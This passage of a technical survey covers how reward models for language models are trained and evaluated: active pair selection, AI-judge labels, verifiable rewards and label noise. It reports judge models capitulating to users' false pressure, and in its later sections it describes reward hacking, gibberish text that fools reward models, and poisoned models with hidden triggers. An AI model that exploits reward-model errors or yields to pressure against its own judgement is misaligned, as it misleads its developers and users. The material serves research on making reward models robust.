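Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich compared the selection rules more broadly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open-weight language models answer each prompt. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model estimated the quality of the answers, a selection rule picked two, and another language model judged them. They used these comparisons to train a separate reward model and, through DPO, a policy.

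They proposed two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another. In the four-answer example above, it would pair A or B with C or D. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the most, given the uncertainty in both scores.

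| Rule for choosing pairs | Policy's gain, average of four benchmarks | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large model's answer against a small model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Both rules that DeepMind had favoured produced worse policies than choosing pairs at random did. Double Thompson sampling tends to select two strong answers, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that DPO learns little from such pairs because the difference between the two answers is small and noisy.

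This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind results. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs, so those pairs need a clear contrast. In DeepMind's algorithm, the highest-variance pair informs the reward model, and the policy also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which need no label. The best pair for a person to judge can therefore differ from the best pair for the policy to learn from.

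The size of the saving also depended on whether the comparisons were used to train policies or reward models. With the two new rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that a sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third. For reward models, Infomax's advantage over random pairs was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that the team counts as significant.

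The last row of the table shows the risk of judging labels by the policies they produce. The method in that row assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters always writes a better answer than one with 0.6 billion. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The policy also did much worse when the team replaced DPO with two other training methods.

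This project also used a language model as the judge, but its evaluation was less circular than DeepMind's. Two of the four benchmarks test mathematics and instruction following. Double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.055 and 0.050 on these, compared with 0.024 and 0.028 for random pairs. These improvements are smaller than the average suggests, because more than half of the overall advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark meant to predict human preferences.

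*AERO* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which pairs to send for labelling during online training. Its experiments use language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from UltraFeedback.

### The missing test with people

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the DeepMind result with human raters. A company could afford the labels. An average American AI trainer would cost $2.60 per five-minute comparison, so 20,000 comparisons would cost about $52,000. Collecting one set of random pairs and one of the highest-variance pairs would show how much selection adds to online updating. The researchers would also need different people to judge the final policies.

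The schedule would be harder to manage than the cost. Because both models update after every 64 labels, training has to wait for the raters. Twenty raters working in parallel would finish a batch in about 16 minutes and all 20,000 comparisons in about 83 hours. That leaves little time to check a batch before the models train on it, which is how OpenAI ended up training its 2019 summarisation models on hurried labels.

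The selected pairs may also be harder for people to label than for the simulator. Hejna and Sadigh found that people often couldn't tell apart the robot clips with the most disagreement. DeepMind's examples suggest that this is less of a problem with text, since the high-variance pairs differed in meaning, but those examples came from an untrained reward model. After 20,000 labels, the remaining disagreement may be about subtler differences, such as an error in one of two long proofs, which a person could need much more than five minutes to find.

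## AI labels in place of human labels

A language model can compare two long proofs far faster than a person can, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that an ordinary AI label costs only a cent or two. Several of the experiments described so far used AI labels to simulate people. A developer who replaces human labels with AI labels takes a larger risk, because nobody checks most of the labels and the reward model learns to reward whatever the labelling model rates highly.

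### How a language model labels a pair

The labelling model, often called a judge, receives a prompt containing instructions, the user's question and two answers marked 1 and 2. The instructions might be to prefer the more accurate answer and, if both are accurate, the shorter one. The prompt ends with a question about which answer is better. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the developer can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". If these are 0.48 and 0.12, with the rest spread over other words, the developer rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.

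The 0.8 is a soft label. A person's choice is a hard label, which counts as 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. With a soft label $q$, the reward model's loss becomes:

$$\text{loss} = -q \ln \sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln \sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the score of answer 1 minus the score of answer 2. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = q$, so a soft label of 0.8 pulls $d$ towards about 1.4. A developer would need many human votes on the same pair to learn as much from people. But $q$ measures how confident the judge is, which may be very different from the share of people who would agree with the judge.

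Judges also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge would give answer A a log-odds advantage of 0.4 on merit but adds 1.0 to whichever answer comes first. It then has an 80% chance of preferring A when A comes first and a 35% chance when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 58%, close to the 60% expected without the bias, but takes two queries per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* instead put the answers in random order, which turns the bias into noise.

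The judge can also score each answer separately, so that order doesn't matter. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge rate every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The Skywork team acknowledged that separate scoring had worked better elsewhere, but decided against it because its human and machine raters would have had to share one scale.

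### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

The use of written principles to guide AI labels goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. The assistant first criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A language model then compared pairs of answers, using a principle drawn at random from a short list. The team trained the reward model on this model's probabilities, used as soft labels, and on human comparisons for helpfulness. When the language model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%.

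Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023). They trained one policy on human comparisons and another on a language model's labels, averaged over both orders of presenting the answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on human labels to the starting policy 73% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 71% of the time. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On a task about avoiding harm, evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human ones. The team estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

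People judged the results, which makes them better evidence than a test in which the labelling model is also the evaluator. But the labelling model in the main experiments was much larger than the policy, so the policy was learning from a more capable model. A developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to supply the labels.

### Sending people the doubtful pairs

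If an AI judge labels most pairs correctly, people can focus on correcting the rest. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model's scores help identify the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. People correct those, the reward model trains again, and the process repeats. The method is meant for organisations where only in-house experts know what a good answer looks like. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of fully human labels while avoiding most of the human work.

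Suppose an AI judge mislabels 250 of 1,000 pairs and the budget covers 200 human checks. Checking pairs at random would correct about 50 errors and leave 20% of the labels wrong. If the checks went to 200 flagged pairs instead, and three-quarters of those were mislabeled, they would correct 150 errors and leave 10% of the labels wrong.

A reward model can flag an AI judge's mistakes when they are scattered, because it learns the general pattern of the labels and an isolated mistake conflicts with that pattern. But a mistake the judge makes consistently becomes part of the pattern. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns the same preference and won't flag those pairs. A developer who wants to catch such errors should also have people check a random sample of pairs.

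*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) uses no further human labels after the initial set. Like SURF, it trains the reward model on its own most confident predictions. These models performed nearly as well as models trained on the same amount of fully labelled data, but the method is also vulnerable to consistent errors.

### A small human set that guides millions of machine labels

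*Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million comparisons that other projects had published, many of them labelled by language models. In an early version, training on 12 million of these pairs without checking them was no better than training on a small initial set.

The team therefore had people verify a small "gold" set and used it to steer the rest of the labelling, in eight rounds:

1. A reward model trains on machine-labelled pairs and is tested on the gold set.
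2. For each gold pair, the software retrieves similar unlabelled pairs. It takes eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently the model got it right.
3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

If the reward model gives the human choice a probability $p$ above one half, the software retrieves $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs when $p$ is 0.6 and one when it is 0.95. This is a form of active learning that targets mistakes people have already confirmed. Gleave and Irving instead tried to locate mistakes using disagreement between ensemble members, which predicted them poorly.

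The rounds produced about a million pairs. A second stage processed the remaining tens of millions without human annotators. It decided which published labels to keep using the judges, the best reward model from the first stage, and another reward model trained only on gold labels. The final models trained on 26 million pairs. The annotators' reported pace implies that people labelled roughly 100,000 pairs, or 0.4% of that number. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000, or about 2%.

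To measure what the human labels added, the team repeated the eight rounds without them, using only language models and a reward model to check the data:

| Method | Average benchmark score at the start | After four rounds | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Machine checks only | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Machine checks only, rejected labels reversed and kept | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
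| Human-guided checks | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided checks, rejected labels reversed and kept | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points after eight rounds, or 8.5 if the developer also reversed and kept the rejected labels. Reversing labels added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, which makes sense because a reversed label helps only if the original was wrong. In a separate check, people agreed with 92% of the human-guided filter's reversals.

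The gain depended on the aids annotators were given as well as on their judgement. In a test limited to the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The three sets of pairs in this test already differed by up to 0.6 points, so 0.4 could be chance. Adding machine-written guidelines for each pair brought the gain to 1.1 points. With search engines and language models to help check facts and run code, the gain was 3.2 points. Without these aids, human comparisons were therefore not much better than using language models alone, which added 0.1 points in a similar test.

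The team also measured how often each method agreed with the gold labels:

| Who labelled the pair | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar gold pairs | 93% | 84% |

These figures favour the guided models, because the gold labels came from people who used the same guidelines and had help from language models. On a subjective question, a person who disagrees with the gold label isn't necessarily wrong. But language models alone fell further behind people on matters of taste than on matters of fact.

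Better judges may since have reduced the value of the human labels. The team added stronger language models towards the end of the project, and the combined judges averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks without further training, compared with 85.7 for the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The judges scored much higher on JudgeBench, a test of correctness (87.8 against 80.0), but slightly lower on a set of people's actual preferences (75.7 against 77.3). The reward model has only 8 billion parameters, so it takes much less compute to run than a group of large models.

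For planning, the paper assumes that a human label costs $0.50, a guided machine label $0.05, and a pair in the automatic stage $0.01. Its sample budget of $50,000 is too small for the labels it lists. The 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided ones already cost $50,000, which leaves nothing for the several million automatic ones. Halving the number of guided labels would free $12,500, enough for 1.25 million pairs in the automatic stage.

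### Comparisons made from web pages

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used neither human labels nor an AI judge. They cut mathematical web pages into short passages and split each into a beginning and a continuation. The real continuation counts as the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the training batch count as rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons with almost no work.

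These labels record only which text came next, so if a page contains a false proof, the false proof is the preferred answer. The reward model can learn whether a continuation fits its beginning, which only partly overlaps with quality. The rejected continuations also have to be hard enough to tell from the real ones for the model to learn much. When the team cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the rejected continuations came from unrelated pages, and the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 0.8 points. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence kept more neighbouring passages from the same page together, and the score rose by 7.7 points.

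The abstract claims that these models "match or exceed" strong supervised reward models of similar size when they select answers or train policies. They don't come close on RewardBench 2. The best one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.0, while the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion, scored 61.3. Results from training a policy with 3 billion parameters look much better:

| Reward model used to train the policy | MATH | GSM8K |
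|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 78.9% |
| 7-billion-parameter model before training on web text | 39.9% | 81.2% |
| The same model after training on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | 43.9% | 81.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41.9% | 83.3% |

The reward model in the second row produced 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained on MATH, even though its scoring layer still had its random starting values. Training on web text added only 2.1. Perhaps almost any training on these problems teaches the policy to present its answers in the expected form. Since an untrained reward model does nearly as well as a Skywork one on this test, the test can't show that web pages replace human labels.

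Fan and colleagues also protected against overoptimisation by adding a simple penalty that keeps all scores close to zero. With the penalty, accuracy in best-of-n sampling on GSM8K rose and then levelled off as the number of answers grew to 32. Without it, accuracy peaked early and eventually fell below that of picking an answer at random.

### Rubrics and judges that reason

Someone still has to decide what the judge should look for. A rubric lists the criteria and the marks for each. For the question about the South African president, it could give three marks for the right name and one for advice to check a recent source. Unlike a comparison, a rubric records the reason for a judgement, and the judge can use it to score any number of answers to the same prompt, so an hour of an expert's time may produce more feedback.

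*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for LMUnit, a family of models that treat such criteria as separate tests. The largest LMUnit model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, slightly below the 84.1 of the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The LMUnit model did better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6) and on prompts with several acceptable answers (90.1 against 81.2). Two good answers can get the same mark under a rubric, while training on comparisons always pushes one above the other.

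Language models can also write the criteria. In the Skywork project, they wrote guidelines for each pair, and people who checked a sample of 500 rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning about the answers. On JudgeBench, the Skywork team compared OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning problems and from 83% to 100% on code, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. More reasoning helps a judge find faulty steps, but it can't supply facts the judge hasn't learned.

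A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore trains the judge's written critique to resemble a person's critique of the same answers, instead of checking only the final choice. This is similar to ReCouPLe's use of reasons with robots and has the same cost problem, since good human critiques are difficult and expensive to collect, according to the paper. Its measure of similarity between critiques was also only 85.7% accurate as a training signal.

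Larger judges may also be harder to exploit. *RewardDance* (2025) treats the reward for generated images and video as a next-word prediction. It reports less reward hacking as its reward model grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters.

### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the judge by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes using such checks for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for general helpfulness. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes training that combines checkable tasks with a model that grades its own answers against rubrics, some written by people.

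Checkable rewards still depend on human work. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that human influence remains in the answer or tests attached to each task. A checking program needs a reference answer for every new problem, whereas a reward model can score a new prompt without a new label.

The checks can also be wrong. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), rule-based checking worked worse than a learned reward model and broke down as the training data grew:

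| Reward | Training examples | Maths | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 20,000 | 58.2% | 26.2% |
| Rules | 60,000 | 63.1% | 20.1% |
| Rules | 100,000 | 51.7% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 20,000 | 63.4% | 30.8% |
| Learned reward model | 40,000 | 64.1% | 32.4% |

Rules probably did worst outside mathematics because a correct answer in history or law can take many forms, and a rule that compares text rejects most of them.

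A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning. A process reward model scores each step instead, which requires far more labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to label the steps, but only for solutions on which an ensemble of scoring heads was uncertain. A solution counted as uncertain if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence was below 95% or their predictions varied by more than a small amount. With half the labels, the reward model matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions.

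Active learning succeeded more clearly here than it did for Gleave and Irving with summaries, probably partly because a step in a proof is usually right or wrong, so when the model is uncertain, it more often has something to learn. Active learning saved computing here, since no person labelled anything. Duan and colleagues later reached 75.0% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, while an earlier model trained on human labels for 75,000 questions had reached 57.5%. The two models probably differ in more than their labels, but AI labels for mathematical steps clearly don't have to make a reward model worse.

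### Which reference answers to pay for

When reference answers are missing, some developers let the policy label its own work. The policy answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how many real answers this method needs. They hid the answers in an existing set of maths problems and let the learner reveal 20% of them during training.

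The training method gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts the average reward for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from the answer. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a reference answer by how much it would change the advantages:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \hat A_i)^2}$$

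$A_i$ is answer $i$'s advantage under the reference answer, and $\hat A_i$ is its advantage under the majority's answer. Suppose the policy answers "12" five times and "15" three times:

| Reference answer | Advantage of "12" by majority vote | Correct advantage of "12" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 15 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 5.7 |
| 20 | +0.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

A reference answer helps most when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but a wrong answer wins the majority vote. The learner can't calculate the gap before obtaining the reference answer, so the team's method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE trains on that answer where it seems most likely to be right. The second predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE gets reference answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and discards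 the rest.

| Policy size | Before training | Majority vote, no reference answers | 20% chosen at random | 20% chosen by CARE | All reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks. Reference answers for a random 20% of problems brought almost no benefit, because the policy still trained on its own wrong labels for much of the other 80%. Choosing problems by the true gap, which CARE only estimates, also did worse than CARE when training kept all the other majority-vote labels. Discarding doubtful labels therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing which problems get reference answers.

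### Whether the policy inherits the labeller's errors

Critics of AI labels worry most that the policy will learn the labeller's mistakes. Wang and colleagues observed this in policies trained only on their own majority votes, which improved at first and then deteriorated quickly. The votes had been getting less accurate before the collapse, because each wrong vote made the same wrong answer more common in the next vote. When the team removed only the wrong votes, training remained stable.

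This is the worst case, because the labeller changes along with the policy. A separate judge that stays fixed avoids that feedback loop, but it can have a constant bias. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, a score difference of 0.4, and a judge adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score. Its soft label then gives the shorter answer only a 40% chance of being preferred. Over many such pairs, human labels will average near 60%, however noisy each one is, while the judge's labels will stay at 40%, so adding more of them will only make the reward model fit the wrong preference more precisely.

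Human labels are also biased. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict human preferences in a public dataset about helpfulness and harm. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four measurements, including the answer's length and whether it refused the request, raised the best result to 0.84. People therefore seem to base their preferences partly on surface features, and an AI judge that imitates people well will reward those features too. Users' ratings are another cheap source of labels, and they are biased too.

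Careful curation can reduce such a bias even when machines supply nearly all the labels. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Earlier open reward models in the Skywork comparison chose correctly on 42% to 63% of these pairs, while the best model trained on the 26 million curated pairs chose correctly on 86.5%. The team didn't repeat this test without human guidance, so the human labels may explain only part of the improvement. The team also reports that language models had strong labelling biases that differed from model to model, so it combined several. As with ensembles of reward models, combining them can't remove a bias they all share, and some inputs fool automated judges outright.

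A developer can measure a judge's bias by having people label a random sample of the same pairs, then correct the judge's average by the difference. Fan and colleagues cite *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which found that when the judge is no better than the model under test, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed for an equally precise evaluation.

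## Reward models tested on reworded, nonsensical and mislabelled data

By early 2025, the best reward models picked the better answer in at least 95% of the pairs in RewardBench, the most widely used test of such models. But a model can get some of these pairs right by relying on wording or layout that happens to differ between the test's good and bad answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *reWordBench* by changing RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better.

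### The same answers in other words

The team made 28 kinds of change, in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Quotation marks around the text, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant web address |
| Everyday noise | Paraphrases, typing errors, mistakes from speech recognition |
| Changes for one subject | Renamed variables in a program, a different layout for the result of a maths problem |

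Most changes applied equally to both answers, so any loss of style affected both. The team tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that name the better answer. Large and small models of both types lost accuracy, and under some changes they did worse than guessing.

In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct answer always gives its result in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under a heading. Swapping the two layouts could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy came from recognising the layout.

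The rankings of reward models changed too. Of the seven that output a score, the most accurate on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Wu and colleagues' count understates the problem because it includes only cases where the order of two answers reversed. Some changes kept the order but shifted the scores drastically, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves.

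Gentler rewording causes a smaller drop in accuracy. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model change the tone of about 1,600 pairs from a public dataset on helpfulness and harm while keeping their meaning. An open reward model trained on this dataset matched the human labels on 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when rewording made the preferred answer sound less positive.

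Some of these errors may not matter much. The reward model disagreed with 26% of the human labels it had trained on, but many of the pairs were hard to tell apart. A language model that labelled the data separately labelled 73% of them as no different in helpfulness or harm. If two answers are almost equally good, a small change in wording can reverse their ranking without making the reward model noticeably less useful.

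### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Their reward model learned from marks that people had given to single answers, so its loss looks different from the one for comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human mark for answer $y$, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of it, and $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a person gave an answer 3 marks, and the reward model scores the answer 3 but its paraphrase 2. The ordinary loss is zero, but the penalty adds 10. Treating the paraphrase as an extra training example with the same mark would add only 1. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so the method needs no new human labels.

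| Part of the test | Standard model, original text | Standard model, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy for both kinds of chat, partly because it lowered accuracy on the original text by 2 to 6 points. On the changed text, it raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three parts of the test and lowered it by 2 points in safety, which the training data didn't cover.

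The penalty hardly helped against paraphrases in difficult chat, and in reasoning it made the drop slightly larger. It helped more against the other changes, even though the model had never seen them in training. It may therefore work more by limiting how sharply scores can vary in general than by teaching the model about paraphrases.

The penalty also improved the answers the reward model selected. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and also fine-tuned a policy on answers picked this way. A language model judge preferred the results from the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases, and this preference remained after controlling for length. But the judge was a version of the model that had written the paraphrases, so human judges would provide stronger evidence. The team didn't test reinforcement learning, which optimises more strongly against the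 reward model.

### Preferences that flip, and signs of it inside the model

reWordBench used the same edits for every reward model, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zurich, used edits chosen to reverse a particular model's preference. It tested two Skywork models, one model trained for safety, and one trained on deliberately poisoned data. Some edits reworded the answers, and others added a sentence that cast doubt on the better answer and one that praised the worse answer. For the poisoned model, the prompt also contained a hidden trigger.

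All four models were vulnerable, including the one trained for safety. The results don't show how common such reversals are, because the team evaluated its detector and repairs on pairs that the model had ranked correctly until an edit reversed the ranking. Some of the reversals may also be reasonable, since an answer that warns readers it may be misleading is arguably worse than the same answer without the warning.

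More usefully, the team found a way to detect reworded pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On the data about harm, a classifier using these features could tell reworded pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with only 51% to 56% for the same classifier using the raw internal activity.

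The team then trained a small correction to the score, without retraining the reward model. The correction restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of the pairs with added sentences, but in only 21% to 82% of the reworded pairs. Added sentences are easier to correct for because the change is concentrated in a few conspicuous words, whereas rewording spreads small changes through the whole answer. Both the detector and the correction learned from examples of the edits, so they are less certain to work on a kind of edit that nobody has thought of.

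### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Readable answers are only a tiny part of what a reward model can score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text with high scores. The search needed no access to the reward model's inner workings, only its scores. The main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The team ran two versions of the search and tested each on 100 prompts, with eight texts per prompt:

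| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Meaningless text from one search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Meaningless text from the other search | 43.8 | 100% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between 43.8 and 17.5 implies less than one chance in 200 billion that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer. Another Skywork model, built on a different language model, gave similar results, scoring 93% to 98% of the meaningless texts above GPT-5's answers.

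Random text scored badly, so the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. The search found specific patterns that the model does overrate, which a random sample would almost never contain. Kwa and colleagues found no such errors when they searched two older reward models, but this result shows why they warned that their search couldn't rule them out.

An ordinary policy trained with a KL penalty is unlikely to write such text. Suppose the text is 2,000 tokens long and the starting policy gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote this text would have a KL divergence of about 13,800. Even with a weak penalty of $\tau = 0.01$, the penalty would be 138 points, far more than the 26 points the policy would gain over a good answer. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty in their search, so they found text that the reward model scores highly but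 that a well-restrained policy may never produce.

### Training on the failures

A developer can also use a search like this to improve the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but another reward model scored very low. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the answers it found had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle.

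The team then paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones and labelled the ordinary answer as better in each pair. They added the pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. With the hardened reward model, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking, and the final policies were better.

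These gains required no new human labels, but the automatic labels can be wrong. If the other reward model underrates a good answer, the target learns the same mistake. The search also can't find an error that both models share, a weakness that also limits ensembles.

The experiment also helps explain why disagreement between reward models had seemed a poor guide to quality. The team's measure of disagreement had almost no correlation with the true score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for answers from the attack. The result for ordinary answers fits Gleave and Irving's weak results on ordinary summaries, and the difference suggests that disagreement is more useful for catching extreme outputs than for choosing between normal ones.

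*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the finding about policies. It combined several kinds of adversarial training and used the resulting reward models to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to stay closer to their starting point than policies trained on the ordinary reward model, yet a language model judge preferred them. One would expect both results if the policies exploited the reward model's errors less.

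Neither project shows that a hardened model would resist the meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack Bukharin's team used produces only readable answers. They suggest adding their own examples to adversarial training but haven't tested whether this works.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped answer

Making a reward model robust to odd inputs doesn't help if its labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer the person had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked why it was better. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

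People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. The missed swaps don't mean that the other 91% of original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one answer and people had to rely on memory. In 34.5% of the swaps, their explanation still matched the answer they had originally chosen. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to match either answer. In 21% of the swaps, people praised something found only in the answer they had rejected.

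The experiment therefore provides better evidence about explanations than about choices. If a slip of the mouse or a software fault records the wrong answer, a rater asked to justify it may not notice the mistake. The rater may even give a plausible reason for the wrong label, which would be a problem for methods such as ReCouPLe that train on reasons. These participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more direct evidence of noisy labels.

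Wu also falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine of them almost always objected, but when the user pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Automated labelling normally collects one verdict without challenging it, so this weakness matters mainly when a model acts as a judge in a longer conversation.

### How accuracy can hide bad labels

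In another experiment, Wu swapped some of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The measure of damage was the reward margin, the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 32.6%. Accuracy on held-out comparisons changed much less, as the results for the smaller model show:

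| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, noisier labels should produce smaller score differences, so a smaller margin isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If 16.3% of the labels are then swapped at random, that answer wins only 77% of the time and the difference falls to 1.2, but the preferred answer still has the higher score. Halving every score wouldn't change which answer best-of-n sampling selects. In reinforcement learning, it would have the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

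Changes in which answer a model prefers are a better sign of harm, and accuracy partly hides those too. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller model preferred a different answer than the model trained on the original labels in 20% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so about 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

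Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. An ordinary accuracy test would catch the 50% case, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information and accuracy falls to chance. Corruption of 10% to 30% is harder to spot. The reward model trained on the original labels was used to score the chosen answers, so any errors it made counted as correct.

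Even with half the labels swapped, the smaller model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length. A policy trained on such a model might therefore learn to write long answers, even though the labels contained no preference for them.

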